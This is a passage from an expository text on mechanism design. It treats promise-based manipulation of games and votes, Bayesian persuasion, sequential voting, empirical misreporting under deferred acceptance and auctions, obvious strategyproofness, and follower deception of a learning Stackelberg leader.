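where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in the original game. Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating from $z$ alone. The outsider has to match this gain, because he really will pay it when everyone plays $z$. He can promise any amount for other combinations, since they won't occur. To get player 1 to choose A and player 2 to choose B in the first game, he must pay player 1 the 1 she could gain by switching and player 2 the 2 she could gain, for a total of 3. The price is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium.

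The formula implies, disturbingly, that an outsider can change the result of an election with promises he never has to pay. Suppose electing a rather than b is worth 5 to each of three committee members. An outsider promises 10 to each member who votes for b, unless all three do. If the other two both vote for a, a member can vote for b and collect 10 without changing the result. If they split, voting for b makes b win, so she loses 5 but receives 10. If they both vote for b, her vote affects neither the result nor her pay. Voting for b is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better, so all three do it, b wins and the outsider pays nothing. By paying each member a penny for a unanimous vote, he could make voting for b strictly better in every case.

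Majority voting between two alternatives is strategyproof, but this doesn't stop the outsider from influencing the vote, because his promise changes what the members want from their votes. If they all agreed to vote for a, each would gain 10 by breaking the agreement. The promise works only if the members believe that the outsider can and will pay, since he owes 20 if two of them vote for b.

Monderer and Tennenholtz argued that finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard when an outsider would accept any of several outcomes, but later researchers found an error in their proof. *Game Implementation* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard, even with two players.

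Private information can make the outsider's aim impossible to achieve, however much he offers to pay. Suppose he wants one type of player to choose U and another type to choose D. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, the first type needs a bonus for U at least 7 larger than the bonus for D, because she would otherwise prefer D in one situation. The second type needs a bonus for D at least 1 larger than the bonus for U. The outsider sees only the players' actions, not their types, so he has to offer both types the same bonuses, and no bonuses can meet both requirements.

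The outsider can sometimes influence the players without knowing their types. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction of 20 items, a bidder may have to report values for more than a million combinations of items. The outsider can promise each bidder a large sum that he pays only if she bids as though she cared only about combinations on a certain list and at least one other bidder does not. For suitable lists, everyone then uses the simpler bids and he pays nothing. He can't check whether bidders report their true values for the listed combinations, but Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that bidders have no reason to lie if the auction never gives a winner items that add nothing to her bid.

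### Players who make promises to each other

In 2005 Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which players promise each other payments before they act. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone knows the game and binding contracts cost nothing.

In this example, each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | 2 cooperates | 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
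| **1 defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, both players defect. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. Cooperating is then never worse than defecting, so both can cooperate, and the two payments cancel out.

But player 1 can do better with a different promise. He offers player 2 a payment of 1.1 if she cooperates while he defects, and 2.1 if both cooperate. Her promise of 2 still stands. If he cooperates, she gets 2.1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. If he defects, she gets 0.1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. She therefore cooperates in either case. Player 1 then gets 2.9 by defecting and only 1.9 by cooperating, so he defects. He has gained 0.9, she has lost 1.9, and the total has fallen from 4 to 3. He never pays the 2.1, but promising it makes cooperation unattractive to him, so player 2 can be sure he will defect.

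### Learning what to offer

A leader who uses offers to influence a follower needs to know what the follower wants. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, study a leader who has to learn this by making offers. The payoffs consist of several goods, such as apples and bananas. The leader knows which goods the follower gets from each combination of actions, but not how he values one good against another. In each round she chooses an action and may offer him some goods to change his response. He accepts if he likes the new response with the offer at least as much as his original one.

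Suppose the leader would gain 6 if he switched, which would cost him two apples. She offers $c$ bananas, each worth 1 to her. He values an apple at $w$ and a banana at $1-w$, so he accepts if

$$(1-w)c \ge 2w.$$

If she considers all values of $w$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, offering two bananas gives her the highest expected payoff in the current round. He accepts this offer if $w$ is at most ½. Once he has accepted, offering one banana would succeed two times in three and earn her 3.33 on average, while offering two again is certain to earn her 4. A leader who thinks only about the current round will therefore never try the lower offer.

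With ten rounds left, experimenting looks better. If he accepts one banana, she can earn 5 in every round, or 50 in all. If he refuses, she earns nothing in that round but can go back to offering two bananas and earn 36 in the other nine. On average she earns about 45, compared with 40 if she doesn't experiment. Srisawad and colleagues propose a policy based on this longer calculation, and prove that it converges to the best offer if the game goes on forever.

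Their proof assumes that the follower accepts any offer that benefits him in the current round. A follower with $w = 0.2$ gains 0.4 by accepting one banana but 1.2 by accepting two. If he understands what the leader is doing, he will refuse one banana so that she goes on offering two.

### Persuading a judge without lying

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and influences the judge through information alone. Both know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad. She therefore convicts if the probability of guilt is at least ½, with a tie going to the prosecutor.

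If there is no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. But the prosecutor can choose which tests to order and which witnesses to question, as long as he honestly reports the result. Suppose his investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability $q$ when the defendant is innocent. After a result that points to guilt, the probability of guilt is

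$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

This is at least ½ if $0.7q \le 0.3$, so he chooses $q = 3/7$. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor can't do better, because the judge convicts only if at least half of the people with that result are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty.

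The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. A full investigation would have prevented every mistake.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method treats the prosecutor's payoff as a function of the judge's belief, equal to 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. An investigation splits her initial belief into several possible beliefs, whose average must equal the initial one. Here she ends up with a belief of ½ in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 40 per cent, which average 0.3. The prosecutor's expected payoff from the best investigation is the value, at her initial belief, of the lowest concave function that is never below his payoff function. Between 0 and ½, this function is a straight line rising from 0 to 1, so its value at 0.3 is 0.6.

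They also proved that an investigation needs only one result for each action it recommends, provided the judge wants to follow the recommendation. They compared this with the revelation principle, which takes people's information as given, whereas here the prosecutor designs the information.

The prosecutor's power depends on his commitment to report honestly. If he could secretly change the result, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that the prosecutor benefits from commitment exactly when his best investigation requires randomisation. In this example it does, because the investigation must treat some innocent defendants differently from others. Even if randomisation were banned, he would still benefit from commitment, because he could commit to revealing everything and win 30 per cent of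 cases.

He also needs to know how certain of guilt the judge must be to convict. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least $t$, he can achieve a conviction rate of at most $0.3/t$ for any $t$ above 0.3, which is one third at $t = 0.9$. If he designs his investigation for a threshold of 0.5 and hers is 0.51, she never convicts. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) observes that senders probably face such uncertainty in almost all applications. The prosecutor can protect himself against a small error by choosing a slightly lower $q$, but a larger safety margin means giving up more convictions.

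*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who can see past verdicts but, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. Suppose the same judge has convicted 40 per cent of earlier defendants. At least half of those convicted must have been guilty, so at least 20 per cent of all defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This secures a conviction rate of at least 40 per cent, and if 30 per cent of defendants are in fact guilty, the rate is 47.5 per cent.

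The same method could sway a voter whose preferences depend on facts she doesn't know. A strategyproof rule wouldn't protect her, because she would honestly report the preferences the persuader had led her to form.

### Voting one after another

Most voting theory assumes that everyone votes at the same time. *Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) models people voting in turn. Each voter knows the earlier votes and the preferences of those who haven't voted yet. An early voter is a leader, because she can't take back her ballot, and everyone after her is a follower.

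The outcome can be found by *backward induction*. The last voter knows what each of her ballots would do, so she picks the best. The voter before her can predict this choice and picks accordingly, and so on back to the first voter. Listing every sequence of votes would take far too long. But if the rule treats all voters alike, the order of the earlier ballots doesn't matter, so an algorithm needs to store only the number of ballots of each kind. Under plurality with 100 voters and three candidates, this reduces about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sequences to 5,151 final counts. Xia and Conitzer's algorithm is efficient as long as the number of alternatives is bounded, and they also found ways to summarise the earlier votes more compactly.

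Sequential voting can elect a candidate whom nearly everyone dislikes. Suppose five people vote under plurality in the following order.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c d a b |
| 2 | c d a b |
| 3 | a b c d |
| 4 | b c d a |
| 5 | b c d a |

If voter 3 votes for b, voters 4 and 5 will also vote for b, their favourite, and b will win by a majority. Voter 3 can therefore always obtain b, and a is the only candidate she prefers to b, so neither c nor d can win. Voters 1 and 2 know this and prefer a to b, so they both vote for a to stop b. Voter 3 then gives a its third vote, and a wins.

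Only voter 3 wants a. Of the other four, two rank it last and two second to last, and it loses to both c and d by four votes to one. Voters 4 and 5 would be better off if they could commit to voting for c, because voters 1 and 2 would then vote for c as well, and c would win. But voters 4 and 5 are followers, and if voter 3 votes for b, they will want to vote for b too, so nobody should believe their promise to vote for c.

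Xia and Conitzer proved that such outcomes are possible under many rules. Their result requires that there are at least five voters, that every alternative can win, and that a group not much larger than half the electorate can force any result it wants. Under these conditions, there are preferences for which almost every voter ranks the winner last or second to last, and the winner loses all but one of its pairwise majority votes.

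Their simulations were more favourable to voting in turn. Under both plurality and the veto rule, more voters on average preferred the backward-induction winner to the honest winner than the reverse. The example shows how this can be consistent with the paradox. If all five people vote honestly under plurality, b and c get two votes each and b wins the alphabetical tie-break. Sequential voting elects a instead, which three of the five prefer to b, even though four of the five prefer c to a.

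All this requires a great deal of knowledge. In *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) assume that a manipulator sees the earlier votes but doesn't know what later voters want, except for her allies. She looks for a ballot that guarantees her the best result whatever the others do. They prove that under some rules this problem is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even though counting the votes is easy. For some common rules, the manipulator's problem is also easy in certain settings. In the example, voter 1 would have no reason to desert c under this assumption, because the four people after her could elect b, her worst outcome, whatever she did.

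## Whether people tell the truth when truth is optimal

The case for strategyproof rules assumes that people who have a dominant strategy will use it. Vickrey thought his auction would spare bidders effort, because each would only have to decide what the item was worth to her. Economists have since tested the assumption in laboratories and in the systems that assign students to schools and doctors to hospitals. Most applicants in those systems seem to report honestly, but a sizeable minority do not, and in some laboratory auctions most bids differ from what the item is worth to the bidder.

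### Bidding too much

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, had business and economics students bid against four or nine others. In each round they gave every bidder a random value between $0 and $28.30 and paid the winner her value minus the price. Afterwards everyone saw all the bids and values. In the second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, the bids compared with the values as follows:

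| Bid | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Below value | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Within 5 cents of value | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Above value | 67.2% | 57.9% |

In a second-price auction, if a bidder values the item at 10, raising her bid from 10 to 11 matters only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then she wins at a price above her value. Kagel and Levin suggest that people don't naturally think of this case. Bidders learned little from experience, because winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. Only two of 21 bidders settled on bidding exactly their value for at least the last five rounds.

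The students did respond to the rules. When winners paid their own bids, about 90 per cent of bids were below value, as theory predicts. In an artificial auction where the winner paid the third-highest bid, over 80 per cent of bids were above value, also as theory predicts. A love of winning does not easily explain the overbidding, since bidders in ascending auctions soon stop overbidding.

### Deferred acceptance

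The stakes are higher when people apply for a school or a first job. Many systems that assign these places use *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares them with the students it has kept. Places become final when no rejected student has a school left to try.

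*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example with three students and three schools, each with one seat. Student 1 ranks the schools b, a, c, student 2 ranks them b, c, a, and student 3 ranks them a, b, c. School a's order of priority is 2, 1, 3, and school b's is 3, 2, 1. School c's order makes no difference.

Students 1 and 2 apply to b, and student 3 applies to a. School b keeps student 2 and rejects student 1, who applies to a and displaces student 3. Student 3 then applies to b and displaces student 2, who goes to c. All three get their second choice. The result is *stable*, meaning no student prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.

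Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Alvin Roth (1982) proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for the students. A student loses nothing by trying for a school that may reject her, because if it does, she competes for her next choice on equal terms with students who ranked that school first.

A short proof uses the fact that all stable matchings for the same lists and priorities place the same students. Suppose an honest student gets something worse than school s, but a false list would get her into s.

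- Suppose she lists only s. The matching that the false list produced is still stable, and it gives her a place. Every stable matching must therefore give her one.
- Suppose instead that she lists her true preferences down to s and stops there. All those schools reject her, as they did when she gave her full list, so she has no place. This matching would also be stable if she had listed only s.

With only s on her list, then, one stable matching gives her a place and another does not, which is impossible.

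Roth also proved that no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides. Suppose doctor 1 prefers hospital A and doctor 2 prefers B, but A prefers doctor 2 and B prefers doctor 1. One stable matching gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs. If doctors apply and everyone is honest, the doctors get their first choices. But A can claim that it would rather leave the post empty than hire doctor 1. Doctor 1 then applies to B and displaces doctor 2, who goes to A. If a rule picks the hospitals' favourite matching instead, doctor 1 can gain by listing only A.

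### False lists in real matching systems

The American system that matches medical graduates with hospital residencies has used a version of deferred acceptance since 1998, with the graduates as applicants. It is not exactly strategyproof because it has special provisions, such as those for couples. But in simulations, at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting.

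*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their lists for the 2012 match but before they knew the results. Seventeen per cent said their lists did not give their true preferences. Many of them cited family or location, so they may just have understood "preferences" narrowly. The 5 per cent who said they had chosen their lists strategically are the clearest evidence that some students misunderstood the mechanism.

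Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, detected misreporting without asking people about it. Applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. Funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions, so hardly anyone should prefer an unfunded place. An earlier version of the article, *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 lists, or 19.5 per cent, the applicant ranked the funded place lower or left it out.

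The organisers had told applicants in several ways that honesty was best. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because this method can't detect an applicant who moves her favourite programme down her list. But many of the false lists probably did the applicants no harm, because those whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as others to submit one.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue that some of this behaviour may be deliberate, because people want to avoid disappointment. Suppose a funded place is worth 1 more to an applicant than her fallback, and she has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. She also compares whatever happens with what she expected. Her average gain from this comparison is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and her average loss is the same. If losses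 count three times as much as gains, listing the place is worth

$$0.1 + 0.09 - 3 \times 0.09 = -0.08,$$

so she leaves it out. For such a person, deferred acceptance isn't strategyproof at all, because her payoff depends on her hopes as well as on her place. Hassidim and colleagues think misunderstanding is the likelier explanation. Both explanations imply that researchers can't simply treat submitted lists as true preferences.

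### The Boston school-choice rule

Even if some people misreport under deferred acceptance, a rule that rewards misreporting may be worse. Between 1999 and 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students by a rule that made each acceptance final immediately. In the first round, schools filled their seats with students who had ranked them first. Schools considered second choices only in the next round, and so on. A student who failed to get into her first choice could therefore find her second choice already full.

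In the earlier example, if everyone is honest under this rule, b admits student 2 and a admits student 3. Student 1 ends up at c because a is already full. She can do better by ranking a first, because she has priority over student 3 there.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | a (2nd choice) | c (2nd choice) | b (2nd choice) |
| Boston rule, all honest | c (3rd choice) | b (1st choice) | a (1st choice) |
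| Boston rule, student 1 puts a first | a (2nd choice) | b (1st choice) | c (3rd choice) |

Because student 1 lies, student 3 is assigned to c, even though student 3 has the highest priority at b. Student 3 ranked b second, and b was full by the second round.

Pathak and Sönmez analysed a model in which sincere students report their true preferences and sophisticated students choose their best responses. They proved that the equilibria under the Boston rule are the stable matchings that would result if sincere students lost their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. Every sophisticated student does at least as well in the best of these equilibria as under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of a parents' group that met regularly to discuss strategy opposed changing the rule. Other families had less success, with nearly 20 per cent of students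 ranking oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27 per cent of those students getting none of the schools they listed.

According to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, this unfairness was a critical argument in Boston's decision to adopt deferred acceptance. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that the Boston rule is popular because it gives as many students as possible their reported first choice. In the example, two of the three students get their reported first choice under the Boston rule, and none does under deferred acceptance. But the number of students who get their reported first choice is a poor measure of success when the rule encourages families to put safer schools first.

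Switching from the Boston rule to deferred acceptance need not help every sincere family. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found in *Playing on a Level Field* that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many sincere students may prefer the Boston rule while many others prefer deferred acceptance. Pathak and Sönmez also assume that everyone reports honestly under deferred acceptance, but the Israeli lists suggest that some families would misunderstand either rule.

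### When the best strategy is obvious

Bidders who exaggerate in sealed second-price auctions usually do much better in ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. In theory the two auctions are nearly the same, because deciding when to quit is like choosing a bid. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a definition that distinguishes them. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any other strategy, judged at the first point where the two strategies differ. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if every agent always has such a strategy.

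In symbols, let $s_i$ be the agent's strategy, $s_i'$ another strategy, and $I$ what she knows at the first point where they part. Then $s_i$ is obviously dominant if, for every $s_i'$ and every such $I$,

$$\sup_{h \in I,\; s_{-i}} u_i(h, s_i', s_{-i}) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in I,\; s_{-i}} u_i(h, s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $h$ is any situation consistent with what she knows and $s_{-i}$ is any combination of the others' strategies. Ordinary dominance compares the two strategies against the same $s_{-i}$ each time. Here the two sides may use different ones.

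Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder in an ascending auction. While the price is below 10, quitting gives her zero, and planning to stay until 10 gives her at least zero. Once the price is above 10, quitting still gives her zero, and staying gives her zero or a loss. Staying until the price reaches 10 is therefore obviously dominant.

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the item at 10. Bidding 10 is dominant but not obviously dominant. Her choice between bidding 10 and bidding 11 takes effect as soon as she writes down her bid. At that point, the worst result of bidding 10 is to lose, which is worse than the best result of bidding 11, winning at a very low price. To see that bidding 10 is best, she has to realise that whenever a bid of 11 would win at a low price, a bid of 10 would win at the same price. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those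 that a person can recognise as dominant if she knows the possible results of each strategy but can't match them case by case.

He also proved that a rule has an obviously strategyproof mechanism exactly when the organiser can carry it out by making each agent only promises that the agent could detect being broken. In a sealed auction, a dishonest seller can look at a bid of 10 and invent a rival bid of 9.99, so a bidder who suspects this should bid less than her value. The seller can invent rivals in an ascending auction too, but the bidder's best plan is still to quit when the price reaches her value.

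The revelation principle fails for obvious strategy-proofness. If an administrator asks bidders in advance for the prices at which they would quit, then runs the ascending auction for them, the result is a sealed second-price auction, and honesty is no longer obviously best.

### Li's experiments

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction and the others ten rounds of an ascending one. They then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only if their bid beat the second-highest by at least a random amount of up to 3 dollars. Finally, they divided four cash prizes in order of priority, either by all submitting rankings at the same time or by taking turns to pick. Both methods are strategyproof, but only taking turns is obviously strategyproof.

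For the auctions, the table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy.

| | Sealed bids or lists | Ascending price or taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | 8.04 dollars | 3.19 dollars |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | 4.99 dollars | 1.77 dollars |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | 3.99 dollars | 1.83 dollars |
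| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | 3.69 dollars | 1.29 dollars |
| Prizes: games with a wrong result | 36% | 7% |

An honest winner in the standard auction could expect to earn only about 4 dollars, so these errors are large. In 2017 Li repeated the prize game with 404 new students, who played only once, for prizes of up to 15 dollars. The error rates were 40 and 8 per cent, so higher stakes didn't reduce them. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the lists from the first experiment and estimated that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest priority as with the highest.

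The advantage of ascending auctions may have a cause other than the one Li proposed. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarise experiments that repeated Li's comparison and added intermediate formats. One format showed bidders a rising price after they had submitted sealed bids, a second let them quit as the price rose, and a third also told them when rivals quit. On Li's theory, the improvement should come from letting bidders quit as the price rises, but this change had no significant effect. They conclude that bidders learn from feedback, and that how organisers present it matters a great deal.

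### What the stricter standard excludes

Li showed that when each agent either gets an item or doesn't, and payments are allowed, every obviously strategyproof mechanism is essentially a generalised ascending or descending auction. He also proved that every obviously strategyproof mechanism is group strategyproof. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is therefore not obviously strategyproof, since two agents in the earlier project example gained by exaggerating together.

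The standard also excludes *top trading cycles*, a strategyproof method for people who each own one object to trade without money. Everyone points to the owner of her favourite remaining object, and whenever the pointing forms a cycle, the people in it trade and leave. Suppose three people own A, B and C, and the owner of A, who prefers B to C and C to A, is asked first. If she honestly names B, she may have to keep A, because the other two may want to trade with each other. If she names C, she may get C. So her best result from lying is better than her worst result from honesty. The same problem arises whichever owner is asked first.

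*Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015), by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski, proves that in general no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategyproof for either side. Exceptions exist when the schools' priorities are similar enough. For example, if every school ranks students by the same exam, the students can take turns choosing a school, in order of their marks.

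Even a majority vote among three people on two options fails Li's test. Whichever option the first voter chooses, the other may still win. Few people would find this vote confusing, so failing the test doesn't prove that a rule is too complicated. A rule that passes may also be hard to follow, since Li points out that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers.

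### Strategyproofness in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish weakened strategyproofness instead. In an article published in 2019, they call a mechanism *strategyproof in the large* if honesty is nearly optimal when there are many participants. The others' reports are independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. For any such distribution and any $\varepsilon > 0$, honesty must satisfy

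$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}))\big] - \varepsilon$$

once the number of agents is large enough, where $u_i$ includes any payments. Bayesian incentive compatibility, by contrast, requires honesty to be exactly optimal, but only for the beliefs the agents actually hold.

An auction sells two identical items at a single price equal to the highest losing bid. One buyer values a first item at 10 and a second at 6, and a rival values one item at 4. If the first buyer bids honestly, she wins both items for 4 each and gains 8. If she bids zero for the second item, each buyer gets one, the price falls to zero and she gains 10. With thousands of buyers, one bid almost never sets the price, so a buyer has little reason to underbid.

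In an auction where winners pay their own bids, the gain from misreporting does not disappear as more people take part. If bids above 6 will almost certainly win, a buyer who values an item at 10 gains nearly 4 by bidding just over 6, and nothing by bidding 10. The gain can also persist under the Boston rule. Suppose schools a, b and c each have seats for a third of the students, a lottery breaks ties, two thirds of students put a first, and nearly all the rest put b first. A student who values the three schools at 1, 0.8 and 0 has about an even chance of getting into a if she puts it first, but will probably end up at c if she fails. An honest ranking is therefore worth about 0.5 to her, while putting b first is worth nearly 0.8, and this remains true if more students are added in the same proportions.

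The main argument for the standard is that designers give up little by meeting it. Azevedo and Budish proved that, under certain conditions, if a mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium for every such distribution, another mechanism that is strategyproof in the large can achieve nearly the same results. A designer of a large market therefore has little to gain from a rule that makes people guess what others will do. Deferred acceptance also looks better by this standard because, as Rees-Jones notes, honesty becomes nearly optimal for both sides in large markets.

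The standard is of little use for judging elections. In a large electorate, a single vote under plurality almost never changes the result, so any gain from misreporting is tiny on average and plurality easily meets the standard. The standard also doesn't address the mistakes in the experiments, where people misreported even though honesty was exactly optimal.

### Explaining the rule to participants

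The simplest remedy is to tell people that honesty is best. The organisers of the American residency match do so on their website, which also has tutorials on the procedure, yet 5 per cent of the students in the survey still tried to be strategic. In Israel, applicants who read the answers to frequently asked questions were less likely to rank a funded place below an unfunded one, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Advice from earlier participants can make people less honest. Rees-Jones cites a laboratory study of deferred acceptance by Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter, in which passing advice from one generation of players to the next reduced honesty over time.

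Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas have proposed describing a mechanism so that its strategyproofness is visible. The organisers tell each participant that the others' reports determine her menu, and that she will get the item on it that she ranks highest. In the three-school example, the other two students' lists give student 3 a menu of schools b and c under deferred acceptance. She can't add school a to the menu by changing her own list, so she has no reason to lie. She still has to trust the organisers to work out the menu correctly.

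Participants also have some reason to doubt official assurances. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that when Google began selling advertisements by auction, it wrongly claimed that bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. In that auction, advertisers bid for several positions on a page and pay the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 90, each click is worth 10 to an advertiser, and her two rivals bid 9 and 2. If she bids her true value of 10, she gets the top position and gains $100 \times (10-9) = 100$. If she bids 5, she gets the second position and gains $90 \times (10-2) = 720$.

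## Faking preferences to a leader who learns, from 2006

Unlike the students and bidders who misreported under strategyproof rules, a follower in a Stackelberg game can often gain by misreporting his payoffs. The leader needs to know those payoffs to find her best commitment, so if she has to learn them from him, he can mislead her to his advantage.

### Computing the best commitment

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a leader who knows both players' payoffs can use linear programming to compute her best mixed strategy, by the method already applied to the game with Up and Down. If $x_i$ is the probability of her action $i$, she solves the following problem for each follower action $j$:

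$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,j) \ge \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,\ell) \ \text{ for every action } \ell.$$

The probabilities must also add up to 1. A computer can solve each of these linear programs in polynomial time, and she keeps the best result.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, use a game like the one below. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

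| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

Let $x$ be the probability that the leader plays Top. The follower gets $1-x$ from Left and 0.2 from Right. The program for Left maximises $x$ subject to $1-x \ge 0.2$, so $x = 0.8$. In the program for Right, the leader gets nothing whatever she plays. She therefore plays Top with probability 0.8 and he responds with Left, which gives her 0.8 and him 0.2.

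The method slows down when the follower may be of several types and the leader must use one strategy against them all. With $K$ types and $n$ actions, there are $n^K$ possible combinations of responses, and the leader would need to solve a program for each. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version of the problem is NP-hard.

### Learning payoffs from responses

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try out commitments and watch how he responds. Suppose she knows everything in the example except what Right is worth to him. She first plays Top with probability 0.5. If he responds with Left, Right is worth at most 0.5 to him, and she tries 0.75 next. If he responds with Right, she tries 0.25. Each response halves the range of possible values, so after ten rounds she knows his payoff to within a thousandth.

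Larger games need a more elaborate search. The leader's strategies divide into *best-response regions*, and the follower responds the same way throughout each region. Within a region, the leader's payoff is a weighted sum of her probabilities, so she can use linear programs again once she has found the boundaries. Joshua Letchford, Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala studied how to learn a single follower's payoffs in 2009, as did Peng and colleagues in 2019.

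*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a leader with several followers. She knows what each type of follower wants but not how common the types are. Her strategies divide into regions within which every type of every follower keeps the same response. With ten followers, three types and two actions each, there are at most 31 regions if the leader also has only two actions, even though there are $2^{30}$, or more than a billion, ways to assign a response to every type of every follower. This is because each type of each follower switches response at most once as she raises the probability of her first action, which creates at most 30 boundaries. Whether she sees the followers' types after each round or only their actions, the paper's algorithms keep her regret over $T$ rounds roughly proportional to $\sqrt T$, so her average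 regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

This research assumes that followers are *myopic*, meaning they choose their best response in each round and ignore what the leader will learn from it. Personnat and colleagues consider this reasonable for online platforms and security patrols. It is less plausible when the same follower keeps coming back. In *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, Chen, Deng and Li (2022) cite evidence that some online shoppers change credit cards to confuse platforms that set personalized prices.

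### Acting as another type

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, studied a follower who consistently behaves as though he had another type's payoffs. Suppose the follower in the example acts as if Right were worth 1 to him instead of 0.2. With these payoffs, Left is a best response only if the leader is certain to play Bottom. If she does, he plays Left and gets 1, five times what he gets by behaving honestly, and her payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.

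The lie's success depends on how the leader breaks a tie. Every strategy earns her 0 against the follower she believes she is facing, so she has no reason to prefer Bottom. If she chooses Top instead, the real follower must respond with Right to maintain the lie, and he gets only 0.2.

He can avoid this risk by acting as if Right were worth 0.99. The leader's best strategy is then to play Top with probability 0.01, which earns her 0.01. At that probability, a follower with those preferences would be indifferent between Left and Right, and in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium he chooses Left. This suits the real follower, because Left is actually worth 0.99 to him and Right only 0.2.

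Pretending lowers his payoff while she is still searching. When she plays Top with probability 0.5, his true best response is Left, which would give him 0.5, but he has to play Right and gets 0.2. She then tries 0.25, 0.125 and so on. He has to play Right six times before she reaches a probability at which he can play Left, and he loses about 3.8 in total. Once she has settled on 0.01, he gets 0.79 more per round than he would from her best commitment against an honest follower, so he makes up the loss in five rounds. A follower who expects to play only a few rounds would do better to be honest.

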